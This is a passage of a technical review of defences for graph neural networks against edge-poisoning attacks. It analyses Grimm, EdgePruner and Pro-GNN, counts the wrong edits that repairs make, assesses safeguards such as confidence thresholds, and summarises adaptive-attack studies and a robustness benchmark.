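After an edit, Grimm resets the network's weights to their values $\delta$ epochs earlier to undo some of the damage to them. Training then continues. Accuracy drops at first, then rises above its earlier level within several epochs.

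### Accuracy under Metattack

The table gives percentage accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Grimm is protecting a GCN.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | GCN-Jaccard | ElasticGNN | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Citeseer | 62.7 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 70.8 |
| Pubmed | 70.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 75.1 |
| Polblogs | 52.3 | 55.4 | 73.6 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 82.1 |

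The result on Polblogs is the most impressive, since many defences do badly without node features. The GCN-Jaccard figure there is odd, because that method needs node features. On Cora, Grimm only matches GCN-Jaccard, which needs no monitoring. On Pubmed it does worse than all four other defences, and falls well below the 84.1% that Jin and colleagues obtained from the words alone. Liu and colleagues mention two exceptions to Grimm's lead, but both are at lower perturbation rates than this one.

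Grimm also had an advantage over the other defences because it could use the information that a tenth of the graph was clean. When it used a separate trusted graph instead, its accuracy fell to 71.0% on Cora, 68.4% on Citeseer, 73.4% on Pubmed and 76.5% on Polblogs. That puts it below GCN-Jaccard on Cora and reduces its lead over ElasticGNN on Polblogs to half a point.

This comparison omits two other attacks used in the experiments. CLGA, which needs no class labels, appears in the transfer test below. For RL-S2V, which chooses edges by reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues report only training times. According to *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (2019), RL-S2V was introduced as an attack on networks that were already trained and stayed fixed, so the original work did not test poisoning.

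### The four claimed advantages

Liu and colleagues claim that Grimm does not harm training, runs in parallel with it, works with different networks, and has detectors that can be transferred to other systems.

The Grimm paper measures harmlessness by training time. Across six graphs and three attacks, Grimm added 4% to 15% to the training time of a GCN, 6% to 17% for GAT, and 25% to 47% for GraphSAGE, the fastest of the three. These increases are modest, but the comparison with other defences exaggerates Grimm's advantage. Grimm's extra time is calculated relative to the network it protects, while the other defences' is calculated relative to GraphSAGE, even though several of them are built on the slower GCN. On Cora under Metattack, this gives the five other defences an average increase of 364%. Relative to the GCN, the same times give an average increase of 75%, and only 19% for Pro-GNN.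 The 19% is puzzling, because Zhou and colleagues found Pro-GNN 190 times slower than a GCN.

Training time also doesn't measure wrong edits, the harm that matters most to a user. A defence that deletes edges and resets weights interferes with training even if it runs quickly.

The evidence for parallel operation is mostly the same timings. Monitoring could well run in parallel with training, since it only reads the network's outputs. Correction can't run as independently, because it replaces the graph and weights that training is using. In the published pseudocode, recording, detection and correction run one after another inside the training loop. Liu and colleagues did not compare a parallel version with a sequential one.

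The best-supported claim is that Grimm works with different networks. This table shows accuracy under the same 20% attack without and with Grimm.

| Graph | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0 → 73.5 | 59.1 → 73.8 | 63.9 → 79.5 |
| Citeseer | 62.7 → 70.8 | 60.1 → 72.4 | 68.8 → 76.9 |
| Pubmed | 70.0 → 75.1 | 69.9 → 79.3 | 72.1 → 74.1 |
| Polblogs | 52.3 → 82.1 | 50.3 → 81.0 | 54.1 → 78.6 |

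Every combination improved, though GraphSAGE gained only two points on Pubmed. Adding Grimm to a new kind of network takes some work because each kind needs its own way of calculating edge trajectories. For GAT, Grimm uses the message from one neighbour, weighted by attention. For GraphSAGE, it recomputes the node's description with all the other neighbours blocked. Accuracy on Cora and Citeseer rose as Grimm monitored deeper layers.

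To test transfer, Liu and colleagues built detectors while training a GCN on Cora and used them, without further training, to protect GAT and GraphSAGE on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points in all twelve cases. Under Metattack on Pubmed, GraphSAGE reached 82.6% with the detectors from Cora, compared with 74.1% when Grimm built detectors on Pubmed itself. Liu and colleagues do not explain why detectors from another graph worked so much better. The detectors used against each attack came from a run under the same attack, so the test shows transfer between networks and graphs but not between attacks.

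### Late detection, wrong edits and informed attackers

Grimm can detect an adversarial edge only after the edge has influenced training. Liu and colleagues show one correction, made at epoch 286 in a five-layer GCN on Cora. Metattack's surrogate trains for only 100 steps, and Zügner and Günnemann found that even an attack planned from the first ten steps could do significant damage. Different networks learn at different speeds, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the harm may well come before the first checkpoints. Going back $\delta$ epochs then restores weights that were also trained on the poisoned graph.

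Further training on the corrected graph can still undo some of that damage. In the illustrated run, nodes that a poisoned GCN had misclassified ended up in the right class. Liu and colleagues don't report training a new classifier on the finished graph, which would show how much damage remains. They also don't say when Grimm typically makes its first correction.

The number of clean edges that Grimm deletes is also unknown, because Liu and colleagues do not report it. For one run on Cora, they plot how many adversarial and auxiliary edges the graph contained during training, and they describe the auxiliary edges as few. Even a low error rate could lead to many wrong deletions, because Grimm tests the graph again at every checkpoint. If each checkpoint wrongly removed 1% of the remaining clean edges, Cora's largest component would lose nearly 500 of its 5,069 edges after ten checkpoints.

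None of the attacks was designed to keep trajectories looking normal. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for other kinds of poisoned data, warns that attackers can often suppress whatever feature a detector relies on without weakening the attack. Trajectories may be harder to disguise than most features. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that making poisoned images follow similar gradient trajectories through training would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack. But Metattack already computes a surrogate's entire training run, including its trajectories, for every edge it changes, so an attacker could add a penalty for unusual trajectories. This penalty would make the attack fail if every successful attack had to bend a node's path, as the proof assumes, but an attack that sent nodes to the wrong class by a straight path would avoid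 the penalty.

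## How repairs introduce new errors

The published results for Grimm and LLM4RGNN do not include the number of clean edges each defence deletes. Even an accurate detector could delete many, because most edges in a poisoned graph are clean. Wrongly added edges can outnumber wrongly deleted ones.

### Counting wrong edits

Suppose an attacker only adds edges to Cora's largest component, which originally has 5,069 edges, and a detector catches 90% of the adversarial edges but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones.

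| Perturbation rate | Adversarial edges | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Correct share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 507 | 0% |
| 5% | 253 | 228 | 507 | 31% |
| 25% | 1,267 | 1,140 | 507 | 69% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Its removals are more often correct under a heavy attack only because there are more adversarial edges to find. At an attack rate of 5%, it could flag only about 25 clean edges, or 0.5% of them, if nine in ten removals were to be correct.

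A classifier may still benefit from such a detector. At a perturbation rate of 25%, the removals reduce the adversarial share of the graph from 20% to 2.7%, but also remove a tenth of the genuine citations. On a clean graph, the detector removes the same share of genuine citations without any benefit to the classifier.

Real detectors may fall short of these rates. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines link prediction, a generative model of graphs and a search for outliers. Without knowing the type of attack, its detector reached an AUC of about 0.8, so a random adversarial edge looked more suspicious than a random clean one about 80% of the time. The detector in the table would have an AUC of at least 0.9. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.8 that flags 10% of clean edges catches only 46% of adversarial ones. To catch 90%, it must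 flag more than half of the clean edges. The attacks in *EDoG* mostly target networks that are already trained, so detection may be easier or harder under poisoning. FocusedCleaner came closer to the assumed rates on Cora at a perturbation rate of 5%, catching about four in five adversarial edges and removing about 6% of the clean ones.

A defence has far more chances to make mistakes when it adds edges than when it deletes them. Cora's largest component has about 3.08 million unlinked pairs, so a scorer that wrongly accepts one in a thousand adds about 3,080 edges. That is 12 times as many as the attacker added at a rate of 5%, and more than twice as many as at 25%.

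SG-GSR's candidate lists greatly reduce this risk. With at most 25,000 pairs to judge, the same error rate would produce 25 wrong additions. The true rate is probably higher, because pairs that already look alike are harder to judge, but even a 5% error rate would produce only 1,250. Limiting additions per node stops one misleading node from gaining hundreds of false neighbours, but it doesn't keep the total small. With three additions allowed per node, Cora could still gain 7,455 edges.

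*EdgePruner* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of letting a defence add edges freely. The experiments used contrastive learning on graphs in which the CLGA attack had changed 10% of the edges. EdgePruner deletes one edge at a time, choosing the one whose removal is expected to lower the training loss most, and retrains for one epoch after each deletion. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products that people buy together, this raised the accuracy of the GCA method from 79.4% to 82.6%. When the defence could also add edges, accuracy fell to 78.4%, slightly below the undefended result. SG-GSR's random additions did similar harm under attacks with noisy features.

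Kato and colleagues then restricted additions to a random 0.15% of edits, and accuracy recovered to 82.8%. They call controlled addition promising, but at that rate a budget of about 3,900 edits would include only about six additions, so the experiment is better evidence for avoiding additions almost entirely than for making them carefully.

### How a repair can make a node worse

A small example illustrates the circularity of alternating repair. Each paper has a single feature. The classifier averages a paper's feature with those of its neighbours and predicts neural networks if the average is positive and theory if it is negative. Node v, a neural-networks paper, has the value +0.2 and one genuine neighbour with +0.6. An attacker has linked it to two theory papers with −0.8 and −0.6. The classifier classifies all three neighbours correctly.

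| Edges of v after the repair | Average for v | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All three (no repair) | (0.2 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.6) / 4 = −0.15 | Theory |
| Without edges between different predicted classes | (0.2 − 0.8 − 0.6) / 3 = −0.40 | Theory |
| Without edges between features of opposite sign | (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = +0.40 | Neural networks |

Because the classifier predicts theory for v, the rule based on predicted classes deletes the genuine edge and keeps both adversarial ones. The next classifier misclassifies v by a wider margin. All of v's remaining neighbours now share its predicted class, so the rule deletes no more of its edges and v stays misclassified.

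Comparing features works here only because v's own feature is informative. Suppose v uses unusual vocabulary and has the value −0.2. On the clean graph, its genuine neighbour would raise the average to +0.2, and v would be classified correctly. The feature rule instead deletes that neighbour and keeps the adversarial ones, which gives an average of −0.53. It would delete the same edge on the clean graph, so v would be misclassified even without an attack.

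Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019) used the rule based on predicted classes outside security, in *Measuring and Relieving the Over-smoothing Problem for Graph Neural Networks*. Their paper introduced AdaEdge, a method for reducing over-smoothing, in which a network with many layers mixes so much information that nodes of different classes become hard to tell apart. AdaEdge trains a network, removes edges between nodes with different predicted classes, adds edges between nodes with the same predicted class, retrains from scratch, and repeats.

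When Chen and colleagues chose edits using the true classes, accuracy on Cora rose with the number of edits. When they used predicted classes, most of the networks they tested still improved, and a GCN on Cora went from 81.2% to 82.3%. But accuracy fell for two of the weaker networks, from 55.5% to 47.9% for GGNN on Citeseer and from 76.6% to 72.5% for HighOrder on Cora. Chen and colleagues traced the cases with little or no improvement to incorrect edits, although AdaEdge already limited edits to confident predictions and to classes that the network predicted well. These graphs were clean, and a classifier trained on a poisoned graph would start the loop with more errors.

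### Pseudo-labels that reinforce themselves

Work on pseudo-labels gives more direct evidence that such errors can build up. In *Deep Insights into Noisy Pseudo Labeling on Graph Data*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) let a link-prediction model add its own predictions to a graph. The model learned from 10% of the edges, labelled a random sample of other node pairs as linked or unlinked, and treated those labels as true. Each predicted link served as both a training example and an input to the next round, so a wrong link could distort the representations of nearby nodes before any further training.

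The model's AUC on Amazon-Photo, another graph of products bought together, improved for a few rounds and then fell suddenly from 0.70 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. It declined steadily on the Wikipedia graph WikiCS and improved on a third graph. Nobody had attacked these graphs, so the model's own errors were enough to cause the collapse.

Pseudo-labels for nodes seem less dangerous than predicted edges. In a test on the LastFMAsia graph, 66% of the pseudo-labels that the M3S method gave a GCN were wrong, yet the GCN reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.5% without them. One likely reason is that a wrong node label affects only training, whereas a wrong edge also changes the network's input. Alternating repair turns predictions into edges, so it is more like the link-prediction experiment than the pseudo-label test.

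Early errors are especially harmful. *Effective Stabilized Self-Training on Few-Labeled Graph Data* (2019) describes how poor pseudo-labels in the first epochs can disrupt later training, using Cora with only one labelled paper per class as an example. Ordinary self-training never removes a node it has added to the training set, so its early mistakes are permanent. Similarly, if a defence starts from a badly poisoned classifier and never restores deleted edges, any edges it wrongly deletes early on are lost for the rest of training.

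A repair loop can improve labels overall even when many of its changes are wrong. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) trained networks on labels from a language model and corrected those labels over several rounds. Only 56.8% of the corrections changed a label to the true class. The rest either replaced a correct label with a wrong one or replaced one wrong label with another, which does not reduce accuracy. In nine of ten settings, the corrections made the labels more accurate overall.

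### Clean and adversarial edges that look alike

Node features can break this circularity only if adversarial edges join nodes that differ more than ordinary neighbours do. Kato and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of linked nodes after the CLGA attack. On Cora, clean edges averaged 0.167 and adversarial edges 0.029. On Amazon-Computers, the averages were 0.495 and 0.297, and the clean edges varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.209. Many genuine links there join products less alike than those joined by a typical adversarial edge. On Amazon-Photo, similarity also varied widely among the adversarial edges.

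The next table shows how much similarity helped EdgePruner choose edges. The versions that used similarity could delete only edges below a similarity threshold. All the results are for ARIEL, a contrastive method that trains partly on deliberately altered copies of the graph.

| Graph | Adversarial edges found, with similarity | Found, without | Correct removals, with similarity | Correct, without |
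|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 12% | 29% | 57% | 34% |
| Citeseer | 81% | 3% | 53% | 21% |
| Coauthor-CS | 78% | 58% | 73% | 63% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 92% | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| Amazon-Computers | 67% | 83% | 51% | 68% |
| Amazon-Photo | 24% | 26% | 67% | 72% |

Kato and colleagues label the figures in the "found" columns as the percentage of deleted edges that were adversarial, but this can't be right. One version deleted only about 11 edges from Amazon-Photo, so its reported 0.22% would be a small fraction of one edge. All the figures fit if they are instead the percentage of adversarial edges that were deleted. The last two columns are calculated from that reading and the number of edges deleted.

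Using similarity made removals more accurate on the four graphs of papers and authors but less accurate on the two Amazon graphs. On Amazon-Computers, classification accuracy was also higher without similarity (84.9%) than with it (83.3%). A defender who tuned a similarity rule on citation graphs would not have discovered this problem.

### When linked nodes normally differ

In a heterophilous graph, where edges mostly join unlike nodes, normal edges also show the usual signs of an attack. Most links in a food web, for example, join a predator to its prey, so a rule that deletes links between unlike species would erase most of the graph.

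Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, compared Cora, where 80.4% of edges join nodes of the same class, with part of a patent citation graph called Snap, where only 13.4% do. Even if every node's class were predicted correctly, a rule that deletes all edges between classes would remove about 990 of Cora's 5,069 clean edges and about 10,500 of Snap's 12,103. If an attacker added 5% more edges to Snap, all between classes, only about one in 18 of the deleted edges would be the attacker's.

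In tests with one change per target, every successful Nettack change on Snap linked nodes that a GCN trained on the clean graph had assigned to different classes, though only 65% of these pairs had different true classes. Checking for edges between nodes with different predicted classes would therefore catch these changes, but it couldn't distinguish them from the many genuine edges that also join different classes. The predictions are also poor. A standard attention network scored only 27.3% on clean Snap, which has five classes.

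Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified network attacked after training, the most harmful edge can join two nodes of the same class. This happens in a strongly heterophilous graph when both nodes have many neighbours. With five classes and a target that has ten neighbours, the other node needs at least seven. A similarity filter would keep such an edge. In their experiments, however, Nettack nearly always used nodes with only one or two neighbours, so this case remained theoretical.

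Adding edges between similar nodes is also risky on these graphs. A classifier can learn that patents in one field usually cite patents in another, and new links within each field would obscure that pattern. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes EvenNet, which avoids judging individual edges by using only neighbours an even number of steps away. In a graph where links usually join opposite classes, a neighbour's neighbour tends to belong to the node's own class.

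### Which safeguards work

Confidence thresholds restrict edits to nodes where the classifier is fairly certain. In the worked example, a rule that ignored averages between −0.3 and +0.3 would have kept v's genuine edge. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea on clean graphs, accepting only the most confident predictions after averaging them over several randomly altered copies of the graph. AUC on Amazon-Photo rose from 0.68 to 0.76 instead of falling sharply. On LastFMAsia, 7.8% of a GCN's accepted pseudo-labels were wrong, while its error rate on the test nodes was 20.1%.

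They also derived an upper bound on the error,

$$\mathrm{Err}\le 2(q+\mathcal{A}),$$

where $1-q$ is the confidence threshold and $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of predictions that change when the graph is slightly altered. For the GCN on LastFMAsia, $q$ was 22.4% and $\mathcal{A}$ was 6.7%, so the bound was 58%. With a threshold of 50%, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that small changes to the graph have only small effects on predictions, which is exactly what a successful attack disproves.

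It is plausible but not established that confidence thresholds help under poisoning. Nettack made a GCN misclassify one Cora-ML paper with a confidence of 0.998, so that prediction would have passed any practical threshold and guided a repair. *Confidence May Cheat* (2022) warns that confident pseudo-labels can mislead training even without an attacker. Thresholds can also be too strict, because graph networks often give low confidence to correct predictions. *Adapt, Agree, Aggregate* (Abdolali, Zakerian and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem and instead looks for agreement among several GCNs, each trained on a copy of the graph with some edges randomly removed. But if each copy loses 20% of its edges, a node with two adversarial edges keeps at least one of them in 96% of the copies, so the networks may agree on a wrong class.

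A single threshold for the whole graph may also be too crude. Thapaliya and colleagues found that a language model labelled 81.0% of papers correctly in one cluster of a class and 21.6% in another, so they require more confidence where the labels seem less reliable. They studied labelling errors rather than false edges, but poisoning may create similar local differences.

An edit budget limits how many edges a defence can wrongly change, but it does not make the edits any better. A defence limited to deleting 10% of clean Cora's edges can remove at most 507. EdgePruner, with a 10% budget, still lowered GCA's accuracy by up to 3.5 points on four clean graphs.

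Deleting edges gradually helps. Kato and colleagues compared EdgePruner with a version that deleted 10% of the edges at once, and their results are some of the clearest evidence for alternating between editing and training. For GCA with the similarity rule, gradual deletion raised accuracy on the poisoned Coauthor-CS graph from 82.3% to 90.9%, but on Cora the gain was only 0.8 points. Part of the gain could come from the fact that EdgePruner can delete fewer edges than the budget allows.

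Soft weights make mistakes reversible. If the defence had halved the weight of v's genuine edge instead of deleting it, the average would have fallen to −0.26 instead of −0.40. The defence could then restore the edge's full weight if other evidence later revealed the two adversarial edges. Pro-GNN uses soft weights, but its experiments don't measure the benefit of reversibility separately.

*Perseus* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2024) avoids permanent deletions by changing the order in which the network receives edges. Training starts with edges that fit well with the words of the surrounding papers and adds harder ones whenever validation accuracy stops improving. By the end, the network has received the whole poisoned graph, so no clean edge is permanently lost, but every adversarial edge is included too. Xia and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on five graphs, which supports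 the method as a whole.

The evidence from attacked graphs is strongest for signals that are independent of the classifier. Word overlap, ratings from a language model and Ma and colleagues' embedding filter all removed many adversarial edges without using predicted classes. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains the whole repair system separately from the classifier and argues that edge descriptions taken from a classifier miss important differences between clean and adversarial edges. Independence prevents the classifier's errors from feeding back into the graph, but an independent signal can still be inaccurate, as the results on the Amazon graphs show.

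**Stopping rules** have a mixed record. Thapaliya and colleagues stop when the labels no longer change, usually after two to four rounds, but v's edges also stopped changing after a single wrong removal. EdgePruner returns the graph with the lowest training loss. With ARIEL on poisoned Cora, that graph had lost only 1.9% of its edges and still contained 88% of the adversarial ones, although accuracy was highest when the defence used its full budget. The same rule deleted a larger share of the edges, 6.6%, on clean Cora.

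Accuracy on held-out labels may be a better guide, and using it would probably have stopped Wang and colleagues' link predictor before it collapsed. Kato and colleagues suggest choosing EdgePruner's final graph this way when some labels are available, but they did not test this. The labels would have to be separate from those that guide the edits, since a repair can overfit the labels it uses.

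## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the accuracy figures for the systems above come from attacks that researchers designed against an undefended GCN and then tried on the defence, so the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. Defences usually do much worse against adaptive attacks.

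GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between papers that share no words. Suppose Nettack adds ten edges around a paper, and nine of them join papers with no words in common. The filter removes those nine, the model's prediction for the paper doesn't change, and the defence looks strong. An attacker who knew about the filter would instead join papers from different classes that share a word. The filter would miss all of these false edges, and any edges it did delete would be genuine citations.

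Attackers who know the defence have to avoid some of the edges they would otherwise add, so each edge they do add may do less damage. The defence helps against them only as far as this restriction reduces the damage, and a transferred attack, which was designed against a different model, can't measure that reduction. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* recounts that one team easily got around ten methods for detecting altered images, and another broke seven of the nine defences it studied.

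### Seven defences under adaptive attack

For that paper, Felix Mujkanovic, Simon Geisler and two colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN edit the graph. GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC change how a network combines a node's neighbours. Soft-Median-GDC, for example, replaces the average with a softened median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme neighbours. GRAND changes the training by randomly blanking out node features and rewarding consistent predictions.

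The team used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of the nodes into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test. Their version of Cora-ML is the same size as Cora's largest component. The attacker knew the data, the model and every defensive measure, and could change edges but not features. Global attacks changed up to 15% of the edges. Attacks on single nodes changed up to twice as many edges as the target had, and targets had between one and 25 edges.

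For comparison, the team also transferred attacks from an undefended GCN. In the global tests, they tried several and kept the strongest for each budget, so even this baseline was probably harder than the usual test. They also tuned the defences, many of which had done poorly with their designers' settings, and tuned the GCN in the same way.

To summarise a defence's accuracy over many attack sizes, they introduced a measure called relative area under the curve, or RAUC. Let $c(b)$ be the accuracy under the strongest attack found with budget $b$, and $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. Then

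$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies meet. Beyond that point, a defender would do better to throw the graph away. The team then rescaled the result so that 0% corresponds to the network without a graph and 100% to perfect accuracy.

Suppose the network without a graph scores 63%. A GCN starts at 83% and falls in a straight line, reaching 63% when the attacker has changed 8% of the edges. Before rescaling, its area above 63% is half of 20 times 8, or 80. A defence that starts at 79% and falls in a straight line to 63% at a budget of 10% also has an area of 80, half of 16 times 10. The two get the same score, although the defence stays above 63% at larger budgets and is less accurate on the clean graph. Beating a GCN that has become less accurate than the network without a graph also doesn't in itself add to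 a defence's RAUC, and this is where Jin and colleagues found Pro-GNN's largest lead on Cora.

For attacks on single nodes, which eventually succeed against nearly every target, the team used the ordinary area under the curve. Across all the settings, the adaptive attacks lowered these measures by 40% on average compared with the transferred ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative loss of area, not 40 points of accuracy. In the example above, the GCN's line would reach 63% at a budget of 4.8% instead of 8%.

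Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and the soft-median method kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML.

GCN-SVD did worst by far. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell below 24% after the attacker changed 2% of the edges, or about 100. The most effective attacks linked well-connected nodes, because the low-rank filter preserves changes around them. These attacks disturbed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an undefended GCN did. But the team found that even effective attacks on an undefended GCN can disturb the large values. This weakens the case for removing the small ones, which is the idea behind both GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN's low-rank term.

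Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for GCN-SVD. Attacks on GCN-Jaccard joined nodes of different classes just as often as attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter had not made harmful pairs hard to find. The best attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features and relied more on deleting edges, which no similarity filter can detect. On the Arxiv citation graph, which has about 170,000 papers, a cosine-similarity filter gave some protection against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one. This test was run only once.

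### The attack on Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN was harder to attack because its graph and classifier change together during training, and an attacker has to anticipate both. The team first trained Pro-GNN on the clean graph and searched for edges that would mislead the trained model. They then added those edges to the graph and trained a new model on it. The attack worked only if the new model used the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. With a different seed, the edges did much less damage.

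An attacker has no way of knowing the victim's random seed, and edges chosen to harm one Pro-GNN model did less harm to models trained with other seeds. The team largely removed this effect by looking for edges that harmed several Pro-GNN models trained with different seeds. The randomness had therefore protected Pro-GNN only from attackers who fitted their edges too closely to one training run.

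Computing the gradient was another obstacle. The strongest poisoning attacks, like Metattack, differentiate through the victim's training, but Pro-GNN's training includes a low-rank step that is very slow and that the team could not differentiate. They left this step out while searching for harmful edges and put it back for the final test, so the results apply to the complete defence. The search also tended to stall until they started it from an attack on a GCN. According to the paper, the attack succeeded only with all of these adjustments.

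The attack was no weaker when the models used in the search left out the low-rank term. This suggests that the term gives little protection against an informed attacker, since otherwise edges chosen without regard to it should often have failed against the full defence. When Jin and colleagues tested each of Pro-GNN's terms alone, the low-rank term was the most useful, but they used Metattack, which took no account of it.

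The paper plots Pro-GNN's remaining robustness without giving a number. It reports that only GRAND and the soft-median method kept an advantage, so Pro-GNN was probably at best about as robust as the tuned GCN. Jin and colleagues had reported a lead of almost six points on Cora at a 5% perturbation rate. Some of that lead may have disappeared because the GCN was better tuned rather than because the attack was stronger.

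Even this may be too favourable to Pro-GNN. Testing a model with one attack can overstate its robustness, because a better attack might lower its accuracy further. Many researchers have worked on attacking the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably less overstated than that of a defence that one team attacked.

The other alternating systems would be even harder to attack by differentiating through their training. FocusedCleaner retrains its classifier more than 500 times on Cora, and differentiating through all of that would take an enormous amount of computation. This difficulty hinders researchers testing the system as much as it hinders attackers. It is not evidence of robustness, since Pro-GNN also seemed hard to attack until someone found suitable shortcuts.

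### A reusable set of poisoned graphs

The team also tested each attack on the defences it was not designed for. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model was the most effective against it. Attacks designed for other models were often effective too, especially those designed for Pro-GNN. This may be because edges that harm Pro-GNN have to work across many random seeds and pass its test of feature similarity.

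The team published the poisoned graphs as a first test for new defences. If a defence loses its advantage on even one of them, it is not robust in the worst case, and its designers can learn this without inventing an attack. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness, which the team illustrates with GCN-SVD. If GCN-SVD were new and the set lacked the graphs made specifically for it, it would pass part of the test, even though an adaptive attack defeats it.

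The set would be an easy check for the newer repair systems. Their designers would only have to run the systems on existing graphs, instead of working out how to differentiate through hundreds of rounds of editing.

### A benchmark with uninformed attackers

In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues assumed that neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method. They compared seven attacks on six graphs in more than 453,000 training runs. In each run, the attacker had 50 target nodes and could make one to five changes per target. They used five splits of the data with three runs each, and tuned every network on clean data first.

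Only two of the nine defences tested, GCN-Jaccard and GARNET, clean the graph before training. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its largest-scale patterns and then prunes it. The benchmark includes no alternating system, not even Pro-GNN, so its results only cover the methods that compete with alternating systems.

The table covers seven of the nine defences. It gives the percentage of targets each one misclassified after poisoning with one change per target, averaged over the seven attacks. The row for the undefended GCN is an average of the team's figures for the separate attacks. RUNG reduces the influence of edges between very different nodes. A dash means there is no result.

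| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 | – | – |
| GARNET | 20.5 | 21.5 | 16.5 | 21.9 | 26.1 |
| GNNGuard | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 19.0 | – | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| GRAND | 20.8 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| ElasticGNN | 25.7 | 27.3 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 22.9 |
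| RGCN | 30.2 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 31.6 |

GNNGuard performed best on the three citation graphs, and its lead in percentage points grew with larger attacks. Its average misclassification rate across poisoning and evasion was 5.5% of targets after one change and 17.6% after five, compared with 18.8% and 33.2% for RUNG, the next best. Of the two methods that clean the graph first, GARNET did better than GCN-Jaccard, which hardly helped on Pubmed. RGCN did no better than an undefended GCN on Cora and Pubmed.

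GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences in the 2022 tests, but it was not among those that kept an advantage. The two results are compatible because GNNGuard removes edges between dissimilar nodes. Attackers who don't know about it mostly add such edges, but those who do know connect similar nodes or delete edges instead.

The benchmark results suggest that attacks planned against an undefended network can transfer poorly to defended ones. Ngo and colleagues included a simple attack that adds or removes the target's links partly at random, without using a model. It ranked last on average against undefended networks on the citation graphs, but it was the strongest attack against defended networks in 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it won 26 of 30 comparisons across poisoning and evasion.

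Ngo and colleagues also ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against defended networks and found little difference from the transferred version. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because many filters ignore every edge below a threshold. The gradient for such an edge is zero, which gives a gradient-guided search no information about it. The 2022 team had to work around problems like this before their attacks became strong. Ngo and colleagues did not attempt this, and they describe attacks designed to defeat a particular defence as outside their scope.

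The two studies also got different results for well-connected nodes because they limited attackers differently. The benchmark allowed at most five changes for any node. In its evasion tests on undefended networks, the three strongest attacks caused 88% of Cora nodes with one link to be misclassified, but only 6% of those with 14. The 2022 study allowed more changes to nodes with more links, and found that the share of misclassified targets hardly depended on their number of links. Well-connected nodes are therefore safer only if the limit on changes doesn't rise with the number of links.

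The 2022 team found that global attacks caused nodes of every degree to be misclassified at similar rates, although the changed edges tended to involve nodes with fewer links than average. STABLE and SG-GSR both treat poorly connected nodes specially, which may help less against an adaptive attack than against Metattack.

### Results on heterophilous graphs

Squirrel and Chameleon are graphs of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages usually belong to different classes. Averaged over the attacks and the undefended networks, a single change caused 34.0% of targets to be misclassified on these graphs, compared with 27.8% on the citation graphs. Five changes caused fewer misclassifications on the Wikipedia graphs (46.9%) than on the citation graphs (52.2%).

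Results on these graphs depend heavily on the choice of attack. When Nettack poisoned Squirrel with one change per target, an undefended GCN misclassified only 2.8% of the targets. With PR-BCD, it misclassified 70.3%. A defence that did nothing would therefore look almost perfect on Squirrel if it were tested only against Nettack.

GNNGuard also has a perfect score of 0.0 on Chameleon, because it deleted every edge in the graph and changing edges can't affect a network that uses none. The benchmark selects only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack, so the score doesn't reflect any accuracy that GNNGuard lost by discarding the graph. The low rates for GRAND and RUNG also need to be read alongside their accuracy on clean data. A passage in the benchmark's appendix mistakenly calls GRAND's lower rates on these graphs a deterioration, although they mean that fewer attacks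 succeeded.

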